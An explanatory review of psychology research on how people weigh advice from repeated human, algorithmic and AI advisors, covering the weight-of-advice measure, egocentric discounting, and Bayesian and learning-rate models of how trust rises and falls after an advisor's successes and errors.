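# How trust in a repeated advisor grows and collapses

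## What do advice-taking experiments measure?

People who return to the same advisor, whether a colleague, a weather forecast or an AI assistant, gradually form a view of how far to follow it. That view rests partly on the advisor's track record, meaning the right and wrong advice they have seen it give, and it can change abruptly after a mistake. Psychologists and management researchers have studied advice taking in the laboratory for about three decades. The advisors in early experiments were other people. Later experiments added simple statistical algorithms, automated machines such as warning systems, and most recently conversational AI, which can argue for its advice. A finding about one kind of advisor may not hold for another.

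### The judge–advisor system

Most of this research uses the judge–advisor system, a design that Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. A person, called the judge, answers a question alone, then sees an advisor's answer to the same question and gives a final answer. In some studies, the experimenter then gives feedback by revealing the correct answer. Without feedback, the judge has only indirect ways of telling whether the advice was good.

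*General method*, a chapter of an Oxford thesis, describes an advice-taking experiment with many rounds. Two boxes of dots flash on a screen for 300 milliseconds, and participants mark which box held more dots and how sure they are. An advisor, which is a computer program shown as a blank portrait and a number, then endorses one of the boxes. Participants answer again, and on feedback trials the correct box reappears. The software keeps adjusting the difficulty so that first answers are right about 71% of the time, which leaves room for advice to help. Other experiments ask for the distance between two cities or the year of a historical event. Much of this is "advice" only in a loose sense because, as *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* points out, in most studies nobody offered the opinion in order to help the participant.

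When the answers are numbers, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first answer to advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a judge guesses that an event happened in 1800, the advisor says 1850, and the judge settles on 1815. The judge has moved 15 years out of a possible 50, which gives the advice a weight of 0.30. The weight would be 0 if the judge stayed at 1800 and 1 if the judge switched to 1850.

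When a question has only two or three possible answers, researchers can't measure how far someone's answer moves toward the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that many studies of AI advice instead use the "switch fraction", or how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. Both measures require that first answer. Without it, an experimenter can't tell whether someone who agrees with the advice was persuaded by it or already thought the same.

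### Egocentric discounting and the benchmark of 0.5

Whether 0.30 is too low depends on how good the advisor is. Suppose the judge and advisor make independent errors of the same typical size, and neither tends to answer too high or too low. Their errors will then often be in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the average of the two answers has half the error variance (the average squared error) of either answer alone. The judge should therefore move exactly halfway toward the advice, a weight of 0.5. Most judges move less than that, giving their own first answer more weight than equally good advice, which researchers call egocentric discounting.

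The benchmark moves when one party is better than the other. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derived the best weight for independent and unbiased answers:

best weight on advice = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

If the judge's error variance is 3 units and the advisor's is 1, the best weight on the advice is 0.75. If the variances are swapped, the best weight is 0.25, so a judge who knows the subject better than the advisor can move only a quarter of the way toward the advice without underweighting it. Under the same equations, going halfway still beats ignoring the advice unless the advisor's error variance is more than three times the judge's, and it beats copying the advice unless the judge's is more than three times the advisor's. Going halfway is also sensible for a judge who doesn't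 know which of them is better, but it cannot remove a bias they share.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 independent datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved their estimates 39% of the way towards the advice. The strongest predictor of how far they moved was what the experimenters had told them about the advisor. They moved 32% of the way when the description suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality, for instance by calling the advisor an expert. Participants' age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference, though very few samples included children or people over 65.

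Some of these figures are less certain than they look. The gap between low and neutral descriptions just reached significance in the main statistical model (p = .037), yet the discussion treats the two as no different. The 48% figure may be too high, because studies with weak effects seem to be missing from the literature. When Bailey and colleagues estimated what those studies would have added, the figure fell to 41%. Even a weight of 48% may be less than the advice deserves, since an advisor who really is an expert should get more than half.

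The reason people discount advice is less settled. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two common explanations, which may both be true. People may anchor on their first answer and adjust too little, or they may favour it because they know their own reasons and cannot see the advisor's. In one study in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, the average weight on advice was only 0.24. The paper's experiments point to confidence and trust, since judges discounted advice less when they became less sure of themselves and when they trusted the advisor more.

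Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tested whether people still give their own judgment too much weight when they know how accurate each side is. The 89 participants judged the direction of moving dots alongside seven artificial advisers, which were programmed agents that did not converse with them. In the first experiment, participants spent 54 rounds with each adviser and saw the correct answer every time. In the second, the researchers also told them how accurate they and the adviser were. The researchers calculated the best possible revision for each trial from both answers, both levels of confidence and both parties' known abilities, rather than assuming that a weight of 0.5 was right. Participants adapted to the different advisers but still gave their own judgment too much weight, even when told both sides' accuracy,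 and this hurt their decisions most with the better advisers. Ignorance about who is better therefore cannot be the whole cause. Hidden reasons could still explain the result, since participants could not see why an adviser had picked a direction.

### What an average weight conceals

Although the average weight is 0.39, few judges may actually move a little over a third of the way toward the advice. Soll and Larrick (2009) observed that people tend either to choose one answer outright, their own or the advisor's, or to average the two. According to Bednarik and Schultze, judges in those experiments chose one answer in close to half of all cases, averaged in about a fifth, and used some other mixture in the rest.

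Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, turned this into a two-stage model. The judge first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it whole or compromise. Only a judge who compromises then decides how far to move. In all three datasets they reanalysed, the weights clustered at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between.

The same fall in average weight can reflect different changes in individual judges, which matters for the study of trust over time. If four of ten judges ignore the advice, four go halfway and two copy it, their average weight is 0.4. If the average falls to 0.3 after the advisor makes a mistake, the six who used the advice may each have become slightly more cautious. Or one of the two who copied it may now ignore it, while the other nine haven't changed. The first case is a mild loss of influence across six people, and the second is a collapse in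 one person.

A weight of zero is also ambiguous, because a judge who keeps their first answer may have ignored the advice or used it as confirmation. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six experiments and found that judges gave less weight to advice that was very far from their first answer or very near it. When the advice was near, they often kept their own number but became more confident in it. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, found the same with high-quality advisors who largely agreed with the judge. They proposed a different measure, the "influence of advice", which compares the probabilities people assign to all possible answers before and after the advice. An advisor who usually agrees with a judge could therefore gain a lot of influence that the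 standard formula would miss.

The formula also divides by zero when the advice equals the first answer, and when the two are close, small movements produce extreme values. If a judge starts at 1800 and hears 1802, ending at 1806 gives a weight of 3 and ending at 1797 gives a weight of −1.5. Researchers commonly drop such rounds or cut the values off at 0 and 1. Cutting them off makes a judge who moves away from the advice look the same as one who ignores it, a difference that matters when the advisor has lost people's trust. The choice of method can also shift the estimate. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a human expert's advice got a weight of 0.55 when the researchers fitted one weight to all the rounds together, but 0.44 when they calculated weight of advice after dropping rounds with a small gap between the first answer and the advice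 and cutting off extreme values. The uncertainty around the first estimate (0.37 to 0.71) includes the second, but a difference of this size would look like a real effect if it appeared between two separate studies.

### Following advice without trusting it

Everything so far concerns reliance, which is whether the judge acts on the advice. Reported trust is what people say about an advisor, usually on a rating scale, and it can't be assumed to match reliance.

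How often people follow advice is related, but not closely, to how much trust they report. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who reported more trust in an AI system followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of .425. Reported trust thus accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

A preference for one advisor need not show up in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to donate after talking to an AI, another person or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, yet donations did not differ between the three groups. This may be partly because human and AI advisors suggested almost the same sum (about £36) when they named one. That would explain why donations were similar in the two groups that received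 advice, but not why the group that received none donated a similar amount.

People also rely on sources they rate poorly, perhaps partly because those sources are convenient. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. They rated human experts highly but relied on them little, and the interviews suggest this was partly because of social barriers to asking them. Interviews and think-aloud sessions cannot show how common this is, but they help explain why people may keep listening to an advisor they rate poorly.

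Reliance is a limited measure because high reliance is good only if the advice is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore treats appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, as a separate question. To measure it, researchers have to count rounds with correct advice separately from rounds with incorrect advice.

### What repeated rounds add

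Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 articles in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. In the typical laboratory study they describe, the judge and advisor are anonymous and have no shared past or future, and the decision takes minutes. In companies, by contrast, people usually know their advisors, and a decision can take months. Most laboratory judges also learn about an advisor's quality second-hand, from a label such as "expert" or "novice". The three percentages from Bailey and colleagues mainly measure how people respond to such labels.

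When an experiment has repeated rounds, participants can judge an advisor by experience instead of by a label, as in Yaniv and Kleinberger's studies of how advisors acquire reputations. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) took the same approach with conversational AI in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them, one at a time, with an advisor. In the first four conversations, the advisor built up a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation tested how far participants would follow it. Only some participants got feedback after each conversation, so the researchers could distinguish between what people learn from the correct answers and what they learn from the conversations alone.

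Repetition complicates measurement because the judge changes too. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, had students estimate distances between European capitals over 20 rounds, with the same human advisor throughout, a new one each round or none. In this experiment and two others, judges' first answers became more accurate over the rounds, particularly when the advice was good. A more accurate judge has reason to give the advisor less weight than before. Experimenters therefore need to track the accuracy of first answers before treating a falling weight as proof of falling trust.

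The pace is also artificial. A participant in the dots task interacts with an advisor far more often in half an hour than most people would over a much longer period outside the laboratory. *General method* concedes that participants may simply be learning which signal predicts a reward, with nothing social about it. Participants in that thesis also rated their advisors' likeability, ability and benevolence after the dots task, but the ratings were judged generally uninformative and not analysed.

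Whether a study has one round or many is especially important when the advisor is a statistical algorithm. Algorithm aversion means using an algorithm's advice less than equally good or worse human advice, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed a well-known set of experiments on appreciation and found that the algorithm label led more people to adopt the advice completely, but did not move those who compromised any closer to it. A single round is enough to detect such an effect, but not to show what happens after the judge has watched the algorithm fail, which is the part of algorithm aversion that researchers still dispute.

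## How much should a track record count?

How much weight a judge should give to advice depends on the advisor's accuracy, which judges outside the laboratory seldom know. They have only a track record, often a short one, to estimate it from. Probability theory shows what a reasonable judge would conclude from that record, and we can compare this with how people actually react when an advisor succeeds or fails.

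### The weight an accurate advisor deserves

Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 20, an advisor's errors have a standard deviation of 10, and the errors are independent and unbiased. The variances are 400 and 100, so the best weight on the advice is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. The advisor's errors are half the size of the judge's, but its answer should get four times the weight because the formula squares the errors. Statisticians call this precision weighting, where precision is one divided by the variance.

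A judge who uses the weight of 0.8 ends up with a standard deviation of 8.9, slightly lower than the advisor's. A judge who moves only 39% of the way toward the advice, the average that Bailey and colleagues found, ends up with 12.8 and would have done better to copy the advice.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* uses the same arithmetic to model trust, which it defines as the precision a person believes an advisor has. The model also covers a judge who consults a second source, such as an AI assistant. If the assistant seems as precise as the first advisor and their errors are independent, the best weight on each is 4/9, or 0.44. The first advisor then loses nearly half its influence, even though the judge trusts it as much as before.

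### Estimating accuracy from right and wrong answers

Often a judge learns only whether each piece of advice was right or wrong. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes a simple model in which such a judge scores an advisor by dividing the number of times the advisor was right by the number of times they have met. The drawback is that an advisor who was right at the first meeting already scores 100%.

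Beta updating avoids this by starting from a prior belief, which works like a few imaginary rounds seen beforehand. With a Beta(2,2) prior, the judge starts as if the advisor had already been right twice and wrong twice:

estimated accuracy = (2 + times right) / (4 + times right + times wrong)

An error should lower trust less when the advisor has a long record of success. After two successes the estimate is 4/6, or 0.67, and one error lowers it to 4/7, or 0.57. After ten successes it is 12/14, or 0.86, and one error lowers it only to 12/15, or 0.80. After a hundred successes, one error lowers it by less than one percentage point.

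After an error, trust falls less when the clean record is longer, but it takes more successes to recover. The judge with two successes on record needs two more to get back to 0.67, while the judge with ten needs six more to get back to 0.86.

The same arithmetic makes experiments harder to interpret. When this judge's estimate is 0.86, another success raises it by just under one percentage point and an error lowers it by almost six, even though the judge gives both equal weight. So if people's trust falls more after one failure than it rises after one success, the reason may simply be that the advisor is usually right.

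Beta updating also assumes that the judge keeps seeing results. In *Metacognitive Bandits*, Kumar, Patel and colleagues modelled a person who learns about an AI's accuracy only by asking for its advice. In their experiment on moving dots, participants were right 69% of the time on their own and the simulated AI 81% of the time, but some participants stopped asking after a few trials. Under the Beta(2,2) prior, an error in the first round lowers the estimate to 0.40, and a judge who then stops asking will never find out that the AI was better. The paper's model therefore adds a bonus to the estimated value of an option whose quality is still uncertain, which encourages the judge to try it again. Some of the simulated judges still used the AI too little, so under-use need not come from prejudice against machines.

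### When one error reveals what kind of advisor it is

Under Beta updating, an advisor's accuracy can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A judge may instead believe that advisors are either excellent, and right 99% of the time, or mediocre, and right 60% of the time. An error then matters more, because excellent advisors rarely make one.

If an excellent advisor is right 99% of the time and a mediocre one 60%, each success is 0.99/0.60 = 1.65 times as likely from the excellent advisor. Starting from even odds, ten successes raise the odds that the advisor is excellent to about 150 to 1, a probability of 0.993. An error is 0.40/0.01 = 40 times as likely from a mediocre advisor, so one error cuts the odds to 3.7 to 1 and the probability to 0.79, canceling about seven of the ten successes. A judge who becomes much warier after one mistake may therefore be reasoning correctly.

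The more accurate the best advisors are expected to be, the more an honest mistake should reduce trust in an advisor. If excellent advisors were right 90% of the time instead of 99%, one error would cancel only between three and four successes.

But a judge who becomes less sure that an advisor is excellent may still have good reason to follow it. In the original example, one error lowers the chance that the next piece of advice is right from 0.99 to 0.91. A judge who is right 69% of the time alone, like participants in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, should still side with the advisor when they disagree. A second error straight afterwards lowers the chance to 0.63, and the judge should then stick with their own answer. The calculation also assumes that a mediocre advisor cannot imitate an excellent one while it is winning the judge's trust.

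### Separate learning rates for success and failure

Psychologists often model learning with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which moves trust a fixed share of the way toward the latest outcome:

new trust = old trust + learning rate × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. The rule can have one learning rate for successes and a higher one for failures. Suppose trust is 0.80 and the rates are 0.1 for successes and 0.3 for failures. A success raises trust to 0.82, while a failure lowers it to 0.56. After the failure, the judge needs eight successes to get back to 0.80. With a rate of 0.1 for both, the failure would have lowered trust to 0.72, and four successes would have restored it to 0.80. Part of the imbalance comes from the higher rate for failures, and part from trust already being high, which left it further to fall than to rise.

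With fixed rates, a long record does not cushion trust against an error. The table shows four judges' trust or expected accuracy just before and just after an advisor's first error. The two judges with fixed rates start at 0.5.

| How the judge learns | Error after 2 successes | Error after 10 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(2,2) updating | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.86 → 0.80 |
| Two types, right 99% or 60% of the time | 0.89 → 0.62 | 0.99 → 0.91 |
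| Fixed learning rate of 0.1 | 0.60 → 0.54 | 0.83 → 0.74 |
| Rates of 0.1 for success and 0.3 for failure | 0.60 → 0.42 | 0.83 → 0.58 |

With the first two methods, the error lowers trust less after ten successes than after two. With fixed rates, it lowers trust more after ten, because the judge always loses the same share of trust and has more of it by then.

Some evidence supports each pattern. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) modelled people's trust in a robot that cleared a table, and the more they trusted it, the more trust they appeared to lose when it failed. That fits a fixed rate, although people near the top of a rating scale also have the most room to fall. Guo and Yang's *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) found instead that most people's ratings swung at first and then settled, as Beta updating predicts.

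Guo and Yang's model combines Beta updating with unequal weights. Each success adds one amount to the count in the robot's favour, each failure adds another amount to the count against it, and trust is the favourable share of the total. They fitted the amounts separately for 39 people who had each worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials. The drones' threat warnings were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after every trial. For most people, a failure added more than a success.

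When the model received a new person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, its predictions were off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. The model did not fit everyone, and Guo and Yang sorted people into three groups: "Bayesian decision makers", who followed the model; "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low however well the drones performed. The data are ratings of automated machines, so they measure reported trust rather than reliance.

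Unequal weights have a lasting effect. If a failure counts three times as much as a success and the machine is right 90% of the time, trust in Guo and Yang's model settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75, and more experience does not raise it to 0.9. The model therefore underestimates the machine's accuracy. A judge may have good reason to fear following bad advice more than missing good advice, but the better response is to keep the estimate at 0.9 and set a higher threshold for following the advice.

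People also hear about advisors from others. *TIP* (2023) extends this kind of model to teams whose members tell each other how much they trust a robot. If a teammate trusts the robot more than the listener does, the listener counts that as a favourable experience. It counts in proportion to the gap between their levels of trust and to the listener's trust in the teammate, so a warning from a distrusted teammate has little effect.

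### Advice that comes with a probability

A track record matters less when the advisor accurately states how likely each answer is to be right. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) considers an AI whose probabilities are calibrated, so that when it reports 90%, it is right 90% of the time. Suppose that two answers were equally likely at first, the judge's own evidence makes one of them 60% likely, and the AI independently puts the same answer at 90%. The judge should multiply the odds, 1.5 by 9, which gives 13.5 to 1, or 93%. The AI's general accuracy does not enter the calculation, because a weak but calibrated AI would rarely report 90%.

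The record can still show whether the advisor's stated probabilities can be trusted. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn this. Each of 200 participants saw 50 answers from a simulated AI with its confidence in each, guessed whether each answer was right and then found out. The AI was right half the time, and its confidence was the only clue. When it was overconfident, participants guessed correctly 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. Participants had more trouble with an AI that was more often right when it sounded unsure, and 44% of those who saw it never learned to use its confidence well.

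Li and Steyvers also fitted a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule with separate learning rates for trials on which the AI was right and trials on which it was wrong. People learned more from the AI's errors when it was overconfident and more from its successes when it was underconfident. A higher learning rate for failures can therefore reflect which outcomes are most informative rather than a fixed prejudice. However, participants in this experiment only judged the AI's answers and never had to decide whether to rely on them.

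People also have to apply what they learn about an advisor to each new piece of advice. Zonca and colleagues found that people used their knowledge of an advisor's general qualities inconsistently from one trial to the next. A judge who knows that an AI is usually overconfident should mark down each of its confident answers, but may not always do so.

### When the advisor may have changed

All these cushioning effects make sense only if old results still describe the current advisor, and Guo and Yang list the assumption of constant ability as a limitation of their model. Advisors often change. A human advisor may acquire a conflict of interest, and a company may replace the model behind an AI assistant overnight.

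One remedy is to let old results fade. Suppose the judge with the Beta(2,2) prior reduces the weight of every past result by a tenth each round. The advisor's record then never counts for more than ten rounds, and after a long run of correct advice, an error lowers the estimate from 0.86 to 0.79. Without fading, an error after a thousand successes would lower it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Fading helps the judge notice a change sooner, but it removes most of the protection that a long record gives against a single error.

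How quickly a person should forget an advisor's older advice depends on how changeable the advisor seems. Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, studied this with 16 pairs of men. In each pair, the player bet on a lottery whose odds he could see. The advisor had a tip that was right 80% of the time and held up a card to recommend a bet. The payments gave the advisor reason to help the player at some points in the game and to mislead him at others.

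The researchers compared 12 models of how the players learned. In the most successful one, the player tracks both how helpful the adviser currently is and how quickly that is changing, and learns faster when the adviser seems unstable. This model had a 0.78 probability of being the right account of a randomly chosen player, against about 0.02 for the comparable model with a fixed learning rate. But the experimenters had told the players that the adviser's intentions might change, so the result shows that people can adjust this way when warned, but not whether they do so unprompted.

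A judge cannot tell from a single error whether the advisor has changed. *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, which uses a version of the same game, distinguishes volatility, where the advisor switches strategy, from stochasticity, where the advisor keeps to one strategy that produces some bad advice. A steady advisor who is honest 80% of the time will sometimes mislead the player, who should average over those lapses. If the lapses begin to cluster, it becomes more likely that the advisor has switched strategy, and the older record loses its value.

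### Is it wise to discount advice from the start?

People discount advice even before an advisor has made a mistake. In *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, Jaquiery argues that this is a sensible adaptation to a world in which advisors may be careless, hard to understand or dishonest. Advice in laboratory experiments is unusually trustworthy, but participants bring habits they formed elsewhere.

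Jaquiery tested the argument with simulated evolution. In each of 100 generations, 1,000 agents made 60 estimates each, using an inherited weight to combine their own answer with another agent's. More accurate agents had more offspring, and the weight occasionally mutated. Agents evolved to favour their own answers when advisors occasionally gave wildly wrong advice, and also when advice was merely noisier than their own estimates. The same happened when all agents were honest and equally able but some expressed confidence more strongly than others, so that listeners misread them.

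These results are convincing in direction but not in size. In the simulations, agents put a weight of 0.70–0.80 on their own answer when misleading advice turned up less than 1% of the time. Advice that is badly wrong so rarely has an average squared error only about a tenth higher than honest advice. According to the precision formula, that should raise the best weight on one's own answer from 0.50 to about 0.52. Roughly one piece of advice in twenty would have to be that bad to justify the average human weight of 0.39 on advice.

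Carelessness by advisors is a more plausible justification for giving advice a weight of 0.39. That weight is right if advice typically has errors 25% larger than the judge's own, and advisors who don't have to live with the consequences might well be that much less careful.

The harm from misplaced trust is also a reason for some caution, at least when people influence each other. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) simulated people who decide in turn whether information is true, with the help of an AI credibility label. The population did worse than with no label when it trusted a weak label too much, but only missed out on the label's benefit when it trusted a strong one too little. For a single judge, however, the precision formula implies that a weight 0.2 too high reduces accuracy as much as one 0.2 too low. Even so, a judge who ignores advice can lose no more than the benefit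 of using it, while one who follows very bad advice can lose far more.

Experiments confirm that people give advice less weight when they are suspicious of its source. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery gave participants equally accurate advice on historical dates from two advisors, one described as always doing its best and the other as sometimes misleading. Even when participants rated the advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first advisor and 0.48 if it came from the second, though the sample was only 17 people. In a second experiment with 46 people, each piece of advice came from a different member of an honest or a suspect group, and the weights were 0.55 for the honest group and 0.44 for the suspect group. Suspicion may not explain all of the difference, because participants were more likely to call advice deceptive when it was far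 from their first answer. The advice they rated as honest from a suspect source may therefore have been closer to that answer, and people tend to give very near advice less weight. In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan independently found that a competitive incentive encouraged dishonest advice and reduced its influence.

These experiments show that people adjust to the situation, but not that they have an inherited habit of discounting advice. They don't rule out such a habit either, because participants gave too little weight even to the honest advisor, whom they trusted. That advisor's estimates missed by about 8 years on average, against 19 for participants' own guesses. On those figures the best weight was roughly 0.85, but participants gave the advice a weight of 0.67.

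There is also evidence that people favour an answer just because it is theirs. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* describes an experiment in which Soll and Mannes secretly swapped the labels on some questions, so that participants saw their own earlier estimate presented as advice and the advice presented as their own. Participants gave more weight to whichever number was labelled as their own, and knowing the reasons behind their own answer cannot explain that preference.

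*Social information use and social information waste* counted 45 studies in which people underused information from others and four in which they overused it. It concluded that no single explanation, evolutionary or psychological, accounts for the pattern.

Jaquiery's simulated agents also received no feedback and could not tell one advisor from another, so the simulations concern advice from strangers. With a familiar advisor, caution should fade as the record grows. The judge with the Beta(2,2) prior expects a new advisor to be right half the time, while a warier judge with a Beta(2,6) prior expects a quarter. After the advisor has been right in 90 of 100 rounds, their estimates are almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.85. Yet participants in the experiments by Zonca and colleagues kept discounting good advisors even when they knew how accurate they and the advisor were. This fits Jaquiery's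 theory only if wariness of other people's advice is what the thesis calls a "hyper-prior", an expectation that experience with one advisor does not change. Such wariness might serve people well among strangers, but it would make them less accurate with an advisor whose record they know.

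## How do people learn which advisors are good?

An experiment in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) shows how wary people are of an advisor with no track record. Yaniv asked 30 students to estimate the years of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again with another student's estimate and could revise their answer. Each piece of advice came from a different student and nobody learned the correct dates, so participants could not learn how accurate any advisor was. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, even though Yaniv paid them a bonus for accuracy.

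Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied advisors who could earn a reputation. They measured the weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much people would pay for it in a fourth. Reputations formed rapidly, and people revised them asymmetrically, which implies that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. The paper links this asymmetry to the negativity effect, the tendency for bad information about a person to count for more than good.

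According to Yaniv, people in these studies responded to the difference between good and poor advice but discounted both.

Beta updating also produces an asymmetry when the advisor is usually right, so the asymmetry in people's trust does not prove that they overreact to errors. To find out whether people react too much or too little, researchers have to compare them with a model of an unbiased learner.

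### Expecting too much of an advisor

*Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking* (Leong and Zaki, 2017) made that comparison and found that people were too lenient. Its 26 participants watched three financial advisors, shown as photographs, predict whether a fictitious stock would rise or fall. One advisor was right 75% of the time, one 50% and one 25%. Participants bet on whether the advisor would be right before each prediction, then saw the result. After 36 rounds with each advisor, they made their own predictions about another stock, each time with a recommendation from one of the advisors.

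Participants bet on the best advisor being right in 84% of rounds, the worst in 23%, and the one who was right half the time in 67%. Betting on this middle advisor did them no harm on average, since either bet would win half the time. But they also followed his recommendations in 68% of rounds, when they could have done better by relying on the stock's recent trend, which predicted about 60% of its movements. When asked directly, they estimated his accuracy at 58%, a smaller overestimate than their behaviour suggests.

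Leong and Zaki then compared two models of how participants had learned. Both begin with a Beta distribution, but the researchers estimated each person's starting belief from their bets rather than assuming one. In the first model, people learn as probability theory prescribes. In the second, which has a confirmation bias, they partly explain away results that contradict their expectations. Someone who expects an advisor to be right more often than not treats an error as if it were partly a success:

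likelihood of an error = b × accuracy + (1 − b) × (1 − accuracy)

Here "accuracy" is any accuracy the advisor might have, and b is how far the accuracy the person currently expects is from 0.5. The stronger the expectation, the more of the error the person explains away. If b were zero, the formula would describe an unbiased learner.

In the confirmation-bias model, the average participant began by expecting an advisor accuracy of 0.62. With the average fitted values, one success raises that estimate to 0.68, while one error lowers it from 0.62 to 0.55. Without the bias, the error would lower it to 0.52.

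This example also shows how the leniency can coexist with the asymmetry that Yaniv and Kleinberger found. The biased learner's estimate rises by 0.06 after a success and falls by 0.07 after an error, but an unbiased learner's would have fallen by 0.10. Someone can therefore react more strongly to errors than to successes and still give errors too little weight.

The confirmation-bias model fitted 19 of the 26 participants better than the unbiased model did, but its advantage was modest. It gave a typical probability of 0.65 to the bets participants made, compared with 0.62 for the unbiased model.

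In a second experiment, Leong and Zaki gave 30 new participants false star ratings for four advisors and told them the stars reflected past performance. The three-star and two-star advisors were each right half the time. Over 28 rounds with each, participants bet on the three-star advisor 76% of the time and on the two-star advisor 42% of the time. When they later made their own predictions, they followed the three-star advisor in 74% of rounds and the two-star advisor in 48%. Participants started with modest expectations of the two-star advisor and did not become too optimistic about him.

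It may have been partly reasonable to keep believing in the three-star advisor. Participants thought the stars summarised a record, and a long record should outweigh 28 rounds. Leong and Zaki fitted their models with a method that favoured weak starting beliefs, so they may have mistaken some justified confidence in the stars for confirmation bias.

In the third experiment, one group honestly rated the advisors after working with them, and a second group saw those ratings before it began. The ratings passed on the first group's optimism and exaggerated it. Reviews are therefore a poor remedy for a bias that the reviewers share.

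In a judge–advisor system, people can overestimate an advisor and still give the advice too little weight, because they think even more highly of their own answer. The participants who predicted stocks had no first answer to defend, because they saw the recommendation before giving one.

### Judging an advisor without knowing the answer

Participants in the stock experiments saw after every round whether the advisor had been right. Outside the laboratory, people may find out much later or never, but they can still compare the advice with their own opinion. Pescetelli and Yeung, in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain why this comparison can be informative. On a question with two possible answers, a judge and an advisor agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they make their errors independently:

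agreement rate = (judge's accuracy × advisor's accuracy) + (judge's error rate × advisor's error rate)

A judge who is right 71% of the time will agree with an advisor who is right 80% of the time on 62.6% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 54.2%. The advisors differ by 20 percentage points in accuracy but only about 8 in how often they agree with the judge. For a judge who is right 59% of the time, the difference in agreement would be less than 4 points. A judge who does no better than chance will agree with every independent advisor half the time, and so can't learn from agreement which advisors are better.

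A judge who takes the agreement rate as a direct measure of accuracy will also underrate good advisors. The advisor who is right 80% of the time will seem to be right only 63% of the time, because the judge counts every disagreement as the advisor's error, even when the judge was wrong. This could be another reason people discount advice when they get no feedback.

People can learn more from agreement if they take their own confidence into account. When a judge is justifiably 95% sure of an answer, an advisor who disagrees is 95% likely to be wrong, so the disagreement is almost as informative as feedback. When the judge is only 55% sure, disagreement is only weak evidence that the advisor is wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung call this strategy "agreement-in-confidence". It works only if people tend to be more confident when they are right.

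They tested the idea with the dots task and four computer-generated advisors. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. In each pair, one advisor was well calibrated, meaning it was always right when it sounded sure and less often right when it sounded unsure. The other's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Half of the 46 participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

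The accurate advisors had more influence than the inaccurate ones, and the calibrated advisors had more than the uncalibrated ones. Both differences appeared even without feedback. The groups with and without feedback did not differ reliably, but with only 23 people in each, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. Participants without feedback also tended to rate the accurate advisors as more competent, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .07).

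A second experiment, also with 46 participants, separated accuracy from agreement. An accurate advisor can disagree often if it tends to be right when the participant is wrong. Each of the four advisors was right about 80% or 60% of the time and agreed with the participant about 80% or 60% of the time, with one advisor for each combination. Participants who received no feedback rated the agreeing advisors as more competent but did not rate the accurate ones higher. The accurate advisors still influenced these participants' decisions slightly more, though this effect barely reached statistical significance.

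Pescetelli and Yeung attribute this small effect to confidence. An accurate advisor disagrees mainly when the participant is wrong, and participants tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so those disagreements should damage the advisor's reputation less. But participants may not have been aware of this when they rated the advisors.

Feedback made accuracy matter much more in participants' ratings of advisors. But even participants with feedback gave higher ratings to advisors who tended to agree with them than to equally accurate advisors who disagreed more, and they changed their answers more in response to the agreeing advisors. Advisors who often disagreed had less influence even when they agreed, so participants had formed an opinion of each advisor and were not just reacting to each piece of advice.

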